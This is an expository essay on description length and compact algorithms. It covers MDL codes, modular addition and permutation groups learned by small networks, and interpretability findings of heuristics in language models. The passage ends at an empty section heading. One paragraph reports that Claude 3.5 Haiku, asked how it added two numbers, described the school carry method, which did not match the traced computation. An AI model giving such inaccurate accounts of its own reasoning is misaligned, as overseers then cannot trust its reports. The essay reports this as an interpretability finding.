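# Do natural tasks have compact algorithms, or do they consist mostly of exceptions?

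## Compact rules, exceptions and description length

Some tasks have a short exact solution. Adding two numbers on a clock face, for example, means adding them as usual and subtracting 12 if the result is above 12. This rule covers all 144 pairs of hours, and with 12 changed to 1,000 it would cover the million pairs on a dial with a thousand positions. Other tasks seem to have no such solution. English speakers can usually form the past tense of a verb by adding *-ed*, but they have to learn separately that *go* becomes *went*, because nothing about the word *go* would let them work that out. It is an open question whether using a language, recognising objects or knowing facts is more like adding hours on a clock or more like learning irregular verbs. Researchers in machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience have all encountered this question.

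The English past tense is a useful first case because linguists have counted its exceptions. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used a database of 4,039 English verbs, of which 168 are irregular. The regular ending has three pronunciations, depending on the verb's last sound (*sacked*, *sagged*, *patted*), so a rule of a few lines covers about 96 percent of the verbs. Whether the task has a compact solution depends on how much the other 168 add to the solution's length, which requires a unit of measurement.

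### Measuring a description

The measurement should apply to the *target*, the function or probability distribution that a learner has to reproduce, and not to the solution the learner finds. A child who memorises all 144 sums on the clock face has a long solution to a task that also has a short one, but her memorising does not make the task more complicated.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code or programming language. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it almost certainly does little more than quote it in full. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, so it can be compressed,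 but only to about 72 percent of its length.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. For functions, which are a better fit for tasks, Rao (2025) defines it in *The Limits of AI Explainability* as the length of the shortest program that returns the right output for every input. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length. Grünwald warns that for small data sets this constant can still determine which description is shortest. The definition also sets no limit on running time, so the shortest program may be far too slow to use. No general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so in practice the length of the shortest known description is an upper bound on the complexity.

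Practical work uses humbler codes. A *two-part code* describes data by a model plus whatever the model leaves unexplained, with the bits of both parts added. In Grünwald's notation the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data once the hypothesis is in hand. Take a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can state Newton's law as a polynomial with a few coefficients, list the heights, and then give only the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes Kepler's achievement in similar terms, as the compression of two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws. A model that is too simple leaves a great deal to write in the second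 part, and one that is too elaborate costs more than it saves. The division into parts is also less artificial than it may look. As *Meaningful Information* explains, one can express even the shortest description of an object in two parts, a machine and a program for that machine to run.

### Ten thousand words in sixteen classes

Suppose each of 10,000 words belongs to one of 16 classes, and a sender wants to transmit the classes to a receiver who already has the list of words. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) sets up its two-part codes the same way, so both sides have the inputs and the sender transmits only the labels. Specifying one of 16 classes takes 4 bits, so a plain table of the classes takes 40,000 bits.

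Now suppose a rule takes 200 bits to state and gives the right class for all but 300 of the words. These 300 are *exceptions*, cases that the rules in use get wrong and that the sender must supply separately. The sender must first specify which of the 10,000 words are exceptions. This takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 300 words from 10,000, about 1,940 bits. (*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* has the same term in its formula for the length of a two-part code.) Giving the right class for each exception takes another 300 × 4 = 1,200 bits. With the rule itself, the total is about 3,300 bits, a twelfth of the length of the table.

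The same sum for rules of the same length but lower accuracy runs as follows.

| Exceptions | Rule (bits) | Which words (bits) | Their classes (bits) | Total (bits, rounded) | Share of the plain table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 1,940 | 1,200 | 3,300 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4,680 | 4,000 | 8,900 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 200 | 9,990 | 20,000 | 30,200 | 75% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 7,210 | 32,000 | 39,400 | 99% |

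Compactness is therefore a matter of degree. A *compact algorithm* is a program that solves a task and is far shorter than a list of the task's cases, but the arithmetic gives no threshold for "far shorter". The rule with 300 exceptions clearly qualifies, while it is doubtful that the one with 5,000 does. Even a rule that fails on four words in five saves a few hundred bits over the table, so we learn very little about a task from knowing that some rule compresses it.

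The exceptions also take up most of the bits, even when there are few of them. With 300 exceptions, they account for 94 percent of the total. Halving the length of the rule would save 100 bits, less than bringing a dozen exceptions under the rule, since each one removed saves about nine bits. An exception takes more bits than an entry in the plain table because the sender has to say where it is as well as what it is. By the same formula, marking which 168 of the 4,039 English verbs are irregular takes about 1,000 bits, not counting the bits needed to spell out their forms.

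### Small rules and rare cases

Some rules fall between a general rule and a list of single cases. *Sing* and *swim* are exceptions to the *-ed* rule, but they become *sang* and *swam* by the same vowel change, so a small rule could cover them and similar verbs. Kirov and Cotterell remark that even looking up an irregular form can be treated as a rule with a very narrow context. Whether a form counts as an exception therefore depends on which rules are already in use.

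A *heuristic* is a simple local rule that gives the right answer, or makes it more likely, on a limited set of inputs. A *bag of heuristics* is a solution that combines many heuristics, with no single procedure covering all cases. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use the phrase in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to describe how several language models do arithmetic. Given 226 − 68, one unit in the network raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180, other units respond to other patterns in the numbers, and 158 gets the highest score because many units raise its score. Subtraction has a short algorithm, so finding a bag of heuristics in a network does not prove that the task requires one.

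For some other target, a bag of heuristics might be the shortest description. It would be if many of the heuristics each saved more bits than they took to state, and no larger rule could replace them. In the example of the 10,000 words, suppose a heuristic takes 60 bits to state, including the conditions under which it applies. When 300 exceptions remain, it has to correct seven of them to make up for its own length. When 5,000 remain, it has to correct about fifteen, because each correction then saves only about 4 bits.

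How soon the useful small rules run out depends partly on how often each kind of case occurs. A *power law* is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law known as Zipf's law, under which the word ranked r by frequency occurs about 1/r times as often as the most common word. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words that obeyed this law exactly, the 100 most common words would make up about 53 percent of a text. The 9,000 words beyond rank 1,000 would still make up about 24 percent, though each is rare. These words form a *long tail*, which is a large number of rare kinds of case that together account for a large share of a distribution.

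A long tail of rare cases makes for a long description only where those cases are also exceptions. In *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014) traced past-tense forms through more than 330 million words of American English from 1830 to 1989. They found that irregular verbs dominate the highest frequencies, while the verbs that enter the language are mostly regular and mostly rare. Because the regular rule covers most of these rare verbs, they add almost nothing to the length of the description.

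Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, think that the game of Go is like that. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, and yet three rules are enough for a player never to lose. For Go, they argue, the number of rules is so large that nobody can know it, and the rules are "heavy tailed", in the sense that after any small number of them the remainder still hold a lot of information about how to play better. Their evidence is that authors of instructional books have long tried to boil the game down and have largely failed. This is suggestive, but it concerns rules that people can write and use. (A program that searched every possible game would be short too, though no computer could finish running it.)

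### Three answers

These distinctions leave three answers worth testing for natural tasks. The first is that a compact core exists but nobody has found it yet. Lillicrap and Kording allow for this when they imagine an intermediate language in which programmers could one day write an image recogniser without training it.

Another possibility is that the task consists mostly of a long tail of separate facts. Lillicrap and Kording lean towards this view and use balloons as an example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones, but none of these facts follows from the others.

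On the remaining view, a short procedure operates on a large store of facts. Zaremba (2016), in *Learning Algorithms from Data*, uses the word "algorithm" only for functions that a short program can express. This excludes both a database of passwords and the translation of Polish words into English, where the correspondences have to be stored one by one. Still, he expects the best translator to store as few facts as possible and to rely on many small algorithms, such as one that turns a statement into a question.

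The second and third of these views may well imply the same total length, since both put most of the bits into stored material. They differ over how that material produces behaviour. If one procedure reads from the store, a person could learn the procedure and look up the rest, but if the task is mostly a tail of exceptions, they would have to learn what to do case by case.

### What a short description would mean for understanding networks

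*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to explain a neural network by working out the computations inside it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility, and holds that what needs explaining is how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to handle data it has not seen. On this view, how far a network can be explained depends on how much can be compressed.

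If a network has mastered a target completely, any account of the network from which all its outputs follow is also a description of the target. The account therefore cannot be shorter than the target's shortest description. If the target has no short description, no faithful account of the network can be short. Rao proves a related result, that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs.

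Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they recommend that neuroscientists, too, study learning and development rather than the finished product. But such code is not a full description of the trained network, because producing the network also requires the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether scientists will always have to include all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in their description of how vision works, though the review is hopeful about finding more condensed descriptions of vision networks.

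Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to systems that output probabilities. Leaving out minor terms, their inequality is

−log Q(y|x) + |e| ≥ C(y|x).

Here Q(y|x) is the probability that the system assigns to output y on input x, |e| is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. As in the two-part code, the explanation serves as the model, and −log Q(y|x) is the number of bits needed to encode y once the model is known. Together they amount to a program that produces y from x, so their total length cannot be less than C(y|x). If the system performs well, −log Q(y|x) is small, so the explanation must be long when the right outputs are complex.

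The theorem is informative only to the extent that C(y|x) is known, and Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing it for practical environments. They hypothesize that no short program will produce good text, based on the failure of text generation before large language models. That failure would be a poor reason to rule out a compact core that nobody has found.

Their result also covers only completely faithful explanations and ignores running time, so partial explanations remain possible. How useful a partial explanation is depends on how many exceptions there are. The 200-bit rule alone would account for a network's answers on 97 percent of the words in the case with 300 exceptions, and on half of them in the case with 5,000.

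## Tasks with group structure have short exact solutions

The rule for adding hours on a clock is short because the hours form a *group*, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The operation is associative, which means that (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). One element, like 12 on a clock, changes nothing when added, and every element has an inverse that undoes it, as adding 9 hours undoes adding 3. The elements can also be actions, such as the moves of a Rubik's Cube, where the order of the moves matters.

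A *symmetry* of a function is a change to the input that leaves the output unchanged. For example, swapping the two numbers in a sum is a symmetry of addition. An *orbit* is a set of inputs that a group of symmetries maps onto one another. A function with those symmetries is called *invariant*. It has the same value throughout each orbit, so describing it takes only one value per orbit rather than one per input.

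### From 87,000 bits to one line

The standard example is addition modulo 113, in which one adds two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each.

| What the description makes use of | Values to list | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,769 | 87,000 |
| Swapping a and b keeps the answer | 6,441 | 43,900 |
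| Adding 1 to a and taking 1 from b also keeps it | 113 | 770 |
| Adding 1 to a adds 1 to the answer | 1 | 7 |

Swapping does not quite halve the table, because it leaves the 113 pairs of equal numbers unchanged. The next symmetry links each pair to the 112 others with the same sum, leaving one orbit for each answer. The last row uses a related property called *equivariance*, which means that changing the input changes the output in a predictable way. All the other entries then follow from 0 + 0 = 0.

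These figures leave out the bits needed to state the symmetries, and the saving depends on those being few. For addition, the Python expression `(a+b)%113` states the whole rule in nine characters, or 72 bits, and the plain table is about 1,200 times as long. Every function has symmetries of some kind, but they don't always shorten the description. In the earlier example of 10,000 words in 16 classes, reshuffling the words within each class still leaves every word with the right class. But nobody could specify those reshufflings without already knowing the classes, so they save nothing.

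### Addition as rotation

Small neural networks can find a solution that uses the group. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on 30 percent of the table, or about 3,830 pairs. The network soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

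From the network's weights they reconstructed the following algorithm. The network first turns the number a into a point on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b. It then needs the angle that belongs to a + b, which it can get from products of the stored values through the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

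and the matching identity for sines. Full turns of the circle make no difference to a cosine or a sine, so the remainder after division by 113 takes care of itself. Finally, each possible answer c receives a score, which is the sum over several values of k of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each of these cosines equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

In principle a single k would be enough, but the best wrong answer would then score 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores about 2.6. Cosines of this form with those five values accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance, and when they removed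 all the others, it improved slightly.

The network has about 226,000 weights, so written out in full it is longer than the table it replaces. But the algorithm that the weights carry out is compact, and it stays compact for larger tables. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By the paper's formula, six random frequencies are enough for a 95 percent chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score when the modulus is 113, and 14 are enough when it is one million.

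Researchers still disagree about the middle step. A rival account from 2023, called Pizza, proposed that some networks add the two points on the circle instead of forming the products, the method called Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 networks trained on addition modulo 59 and concluded that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. In the networks thought to use Clock, the first layer after attention held the same flat disc of summed points as in the Pizza networks. McCracken and colleagues treat both methods as versions of a more abstract one, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem recovers a number below 91, for example, from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. A prime such as 113 has no such factors, so each unit in the network responds instead to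 a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the overlap of these sets identifies the answer.

None of this affects how short the solution is, since all the versions start with points on circles and end with sums of cosines. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that study after study has found a circle in two dimensions, although a general theory of classifiers predicts a structure with one dimension fewer than there are answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

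Multiplication modulo a prime seemed for a while to lack a solution of this kind, which shows that a task can look like a mass of detail until somebody finds the right coordinates for it. Analyses found every frequency in use, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to looking for the wrong waves. Every non-zero remainder modulo 113 is a power of 3, so two of them can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3 to the power 4 and 7 is the remainder of 3 to the power 8, so their product is the remainder of 3 to the power 12, which is 2. The exponents add modulo 112, and once the analysis used waves that suit the exponents, only a few frequencies remained.

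### Rearrangements of five objects

Addition is an especially simple group operation because the order of the numbers does not matter. Order does matter in S5, the group formed by the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Its table has 14,400 entries and takes about 99,000 bits, while the rule is just to carry out one rearrangement and then the other. Even without this rule, associativity would shorten the table a good deal. Every rearrangement is a sequence of two basic ones, which swap the first two objects or move all five along by one place, so it is enough to list what each of the 120 elements becomes when either basic rearrangement follows it. That list has 240 entries and takes about 1,700 bits.

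Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric algorithm to any finite group using *representations*. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and their entries are the sines and cosines above. In general, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. To score each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal. The sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. In their main S5 network, two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. They reported the same algorithm for seven groups, with four training runs each, although the representations differed between runs.

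Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, the rearrangements of six objects, and came to a different conclusion. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the group, and its *cosets* are the equal-sized blocks it divides the group into. For example, all rearrangements that put a given object in a given place form a coset. In their account, a typical unit becomes active only if the combined rearrangement lies outside a particular coset, so its activity rules out one object for one place. S5 has 25 combinations of object and place, which together identify the rearrangement. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. When they replaced the networks' activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the absolute value,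 accuracy stayed perfect and the error fell further, as their account predicts but the matrix multiplication account does not.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices in these networks permute a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A unit that measures one of these vectors along a fixed direction fits both accounts. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) makes the relation precise. A whole matrix distinguishes all elements except those that share the same matrix, while a single vector moved by the matrices distinguishes only cosets. Even so, Wu and colleagues could explain only about half of their 100 S5 networks. For 45 of the 100, a check based on the explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent.

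*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since proved part of this for an idealised two-layer network trained on the complete table of any finite group. With probability one, each unit ends up using a single irreducible representation (one that does not break down into smaller ones) together with its mirror image. Because the training data include the complete table, the proof does not explain how networks fill in entries left out of training.

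In the coset account, the network adds up 25 separate tests, each of which only excludes an object from a place. All 25 are copies of one test with different labels, so a program could generate them from a single line, even though the network looks a lot like a bag of heuristics. A solution with many parts can therefore have a short description if the parts follow from one another.

Even a task with a short rule can require a much larger solution if the network has too few sequential steps to apply the rule. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that combine a sequence of group elements. A two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, on the order of a million units for 20 elements. A network that works through the sequence one element at a time needs only 20 steps, and one that combines neighbouring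 pairs in parallel needs about five layers.

### Where the argument stops

These results do not show that natural tasks have compact algorithms. Researchers chose modular addition and S5 because both already had short rules and full tables small enough to check. Stander and colleagues list these advantages and add that the work was still hard.

The symmetry also has to be exact for the table to shrink to one line. Changing the answer to 20 + 30 from 50 to 7, for example, adds an exception to the description that takes about 14 bits to locate and 7 to state. Four such exceptions take more bits than the rule. If one entry in a hundred is altered at random, the exceptions take about 1,900 bits, which is only 2 percent of the full table but 26 times the length of the rule.

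Many natural tasks have exact or nearly exact symmetries. Marchetti and colleagues mention that renumbering a molecule's atoms leaves its physical properties unchanged, and that a shifted image still shows the same scene. They infer that many of the tasks people train networks on are at their core computations over groups. That seems too strong. Ten identical atoms can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, so the symmetry removes a great deal of repetition, but it doesn't help work out the energy of any particular arrangement. Modular addition has a short solution because its symmetries leave almost nothing else to specify. A natural task may have just as many symmetries and still have an enormous number of orbits (sets of inputs that the symmetries make equivalent), each with its own value.

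### Short to state, hard to find

Even a task with a very short rule can be hard to learn. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that small training sets slow learning, especially when the task is a modular polynomial rather than plain addition. Sparse parity is a more extreme case. The input might be a string of 100 bits, of which only 10 matter, and the answer is whether those 10 contain an odd or even number of 1s.

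This task has group structure as well. Flipping any of the 90 irrelevant bits leaves the answer unchanged, and so does flipping any two of the relevant ones. These symmetries divide all 2^100 inputs into two orbits. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which 10 bits matter, so the program needs 44 bits to specify the choice, plus a line of code.

Learning the rule takes few examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) puts the number needed to single out the right set on the order of k log n, where k is the number of relevant bits and n the length of the string. Finding that set is hard because a set with nine of the right bits and one wrong one predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so a learner gets no hint that it is close. Learners that see only noisy averages over the data, which include gradient descent when its gradients are not accurate enough, provably can do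 little better than try the possible sets one by one. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that a variant of gradient descent attains this limit.

A different method avoids the search by treating each example as a linear equation modulo 2. Somewhat more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve for the relevant bits with school algebra. This works only if the labels contain no errors. Researchers believe that no fast method exists when even a small share of the labels are wrong, although the target is as short as before.

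## Heuristics found in language models where a short algorithm exists

Ordinary addition has an even shorter rule than addition modulo 113, since the Python expression `a+b` is only three characters long. Language models trained on general text can also add and subtract small numbers, but researchers studying how they do this have found large collections of heuristics, which the task does not require.

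### Subtracting 68 from 226

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt was two numbers from 0 to 300 with one of the four operators between them, followed by an equals sign. Each number, including the answer, had to be a single *token*, the unit of text a language model reads and writes.

To find the components that matter, the researchers ran a model on a prompt such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as 21 + 17. If 158 became less likely or 38 more likely, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. When the researchers held all other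 components at their average activity, the right answer kept 96 percent of its score. About 200 units (1.5 percent) in each of those feed-forward layers were enough.

Most of these units respond to patterns that people can recognise. Some respond when a number or the result falls within a range, such as 150 to 180. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, to digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or to two equal numbers. In division, some units raise the scores of a few unrelated results, such as 4, 5 and 7. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important units for each operator to at least one such heuristic. A unit matched a heuristic if more than 60 percent of the prompts that activated the unit most fitted that heuristic.

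A few patterns of these kinds are enough to identify an answer. For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The network, however, adds up the scores from all the units instead of eliminating candidates one by one.

Nikankin and colleagues then disabled units to test whether they cause the answers. Disabling all the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and had less effect on other prompts. Many answers stayed correct because other heuristics also supported them. In a second experiment, they disabled units whose heuristics fit each prompt. Disabling 25 of these per layer brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero, while disabling as many at random lowered it far less. The prompts that Llama3-8B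 got wrong had more matching units on average than those it got right, so a shortage of heuristics did not cause the errors. However, the units gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the prompts it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The heuristics built up gradually, and those present at the end already accounted for 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution at the intermediate stages. They found no sign of a sudden change like the one in the small networks trained on modular addition, and they think it unlikely that the model ever used a separate algorithm.

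### Rotation and lookup

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Using the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that the models represent each number on a generalised *helix*. One coordinate grows in proportion to the number, and the others place it on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. The position on the 10-step circle, for instance, gives the last digit. They propose that the models add two numbers, a and b, by rotating the position of a through the angle for b, much as small networks do in modular addition.

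As evidence, they replaced the activity at the final position with the best-fitting helix for a + b. In some layers of GPT-J, this preserved the right answer better than a standard statistical summary with three times as many dimensions. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, and they acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods the model uses. The helix also fit some other tasks less well, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

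In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result: a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other looks up the last digit in a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the trace. The researchers caution that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

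These accounts seem to describe much the same process at different levels. A unit that responds to results ending in 8 repeats every ten numbers, so it could be using the 10-step circle. The approximate-size path needs only the straight coordinate or the largest circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide more direct evidence. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they found 28 units, about 0.2 percent of the layer, in clusters that each compute the sum on a circle of a different size. Goodfire, the company where they did the work, uses 6 + 8 as an example in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The sum is 0 on the 2-step circle, 4 on the 5-step circle and 4 on the 10-step circle, and the larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 and 24. The seemingly unrelated heuristics may therefore be one formula repeated with different periods.

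That would not explain why Nikankin and colleagues' list includes remainders for division by 3, 7 and 11, which do not match any of the circles. It also would not explain why Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer the model's answers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

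The same 28 units also work on months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Its representations of the months form a circle, so it could have moved six places around that instead. It answers 82 percent of such questions correctly for steps of up to a year, and most of its errors occur when the answer passes December. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal sum from questions the model had got wrong into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the correct total 63 percent of the time. In those cases the addition had worked and the conversion to a month had failed. The model's method therefore depends partly on what it has learned for other tasks, and is a poor guide to the structure of this one.

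### Legal moves in Othello

In the board game Othello, a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A short program can track the board and list the legal moves. OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, learned to predict legal moves from the move lists of random games. Its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 times. A 2024 analysis, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, concluded that OthelloGPT is probably a bag of heuristics too.

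The network first reconstructs the board and then works out which moves are legal. In the second stage, many units detect the lines that make one particular move legal. The rule for legal moves gives 1,036 such patterns across all squares, directions and lengths, and units in three of the layers detect about three quarters of them almost without error. But a program could generate all 1,036 with a short loop, so this part of the network's heuristics has a short description.

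The rules for reconstructing the board are less tidy. According to one, if a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. No one has yet found a short program that generates rules of this kind.

In reply to the analysis, some readers argued that a transformer of this size may have no better option. Which discs change colour on a move depends on the colours left by the previous move, and so on back to the start of the game. An ordinary program would update the board up to 60 times in a row. OthelloGPT has only eight layers for this and cannot feed a finished board back into its early layers for the next move, so it has to combine partial evidence.

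Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave each board a random label and trained similar networks on small samples of these labels. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 (1 is perfect), about the same as one with no training on Othello (0.71). When they trained a network to output the board itself, its wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Those errors make no difference to predicting the set of legal moves, which was the original target.

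### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position in solar systems it had not seen. Newton's law of gravitation, which governs all these orbits, fits on one line. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

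To see whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, they trained it further to predict forces and searched for the formula that best described its output. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A comparison model given direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The researchers concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

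This is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law of gravitation to the new task, but weaker evidence of how it predicted positions. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so each orbit is an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric rules, which are also short, would have been enough to predict it. A planet's mass also has very little effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues mention a graph neural network from 2023 that recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

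### Other reasons for heuristics

A network may end up with heuristics because of its design, even if the task is simple. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, while the addition method taught in school takes more steps as the numbers get longer. Llama3-8B also reads 226 as a single token, which hides the digits that the school method needs. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models reading one digit at a time may work differently.

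Training can have the same effect. A single heuristic improves some answers immediately, but half of an algorithm may not improve any. In sparse parity, for example, knowing nine of the ten relevant bits does not help predict the answer. Heuristics should therefore accumulate early in training, and their gradual development in Pythia-6.9B is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Limited data can also leave several solutions equally good. If a network is trained only on numbers below 300, a method that fails on larger numbers does not increase its training loss.

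Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit on depth, because each new token allows another pass through all the layers and the network can read its earlier results. One step of long addition takes two digits and a carry and returns a digit and a carry. Listing all 200 cases takes about 860 bits, and a short loop extends them to numbers of any length, whereas a table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 would take about 11 million bits. In Othello, a network that wrote out the board after every move would only have to apply the rule for changing colours for one move at a time.

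A network with a calculator only has to detect when a sum is needed and supply the numbers, although the calculator's code then counts towards the length of the whole solution. Detecting the need for a sum can be harder than doing the addition. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item was the year, 1995. Predicting that year by addition requires knowledge of roughly when the journal began, which a calculator cannot work out.

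### An upper bound

A network that solves a task, together with a list of corrections for any mistakes it makes, is one description of the task. The length of that description is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

For addition, the bound is extremely loose. The 3,200 units that Nikankin and colleagues identified for addition in Llama3-8B have about 39 million weights, or roughly 630 million bits at 16 bits per weight. A plain table of the same sums takes about 840,000 bits, and `a+b` takes 24. If 30 bits were enough to state what each unit does, describing all the units would take 96,000 bits, still 4,000 times the length of `a+b`. Finding a pattern among the heuristics, such as the circles, can lower the figure further, but a pattern may exist even if no one finds it.

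The network's behaviour, including its errors, can have a much shorter description than its mechanism. Llama3.1-8B gets 98 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums right. The rule `a+b` and a list of the roughly 200 errors reproduce all its answers in about 2,900 bits, which is 4 percent of the size of a full table of the answers.

These comparisons are possible only because the rule for addition is already known. Where no short rule is known, as in recognising objects or using a language, a bag of heuristics still gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, but nothing in the network shows how close that bound is.

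## Why a short generating process need not give a short, fast predictor

We can also look for a short description by starting from the source of the data instead of a trained network. A *generating process* is the mechanism that produces the data, such as physical laws, the rules of a game or a grammar. The known fundamental laws of physics fit on a page or so, and everything that people say, see or write down happens according to them. This does not show that using a language or recognising objects has a compact algorithm, because the laws are only part of the description of the data, and running them may take far too long.

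### What the laws leave out

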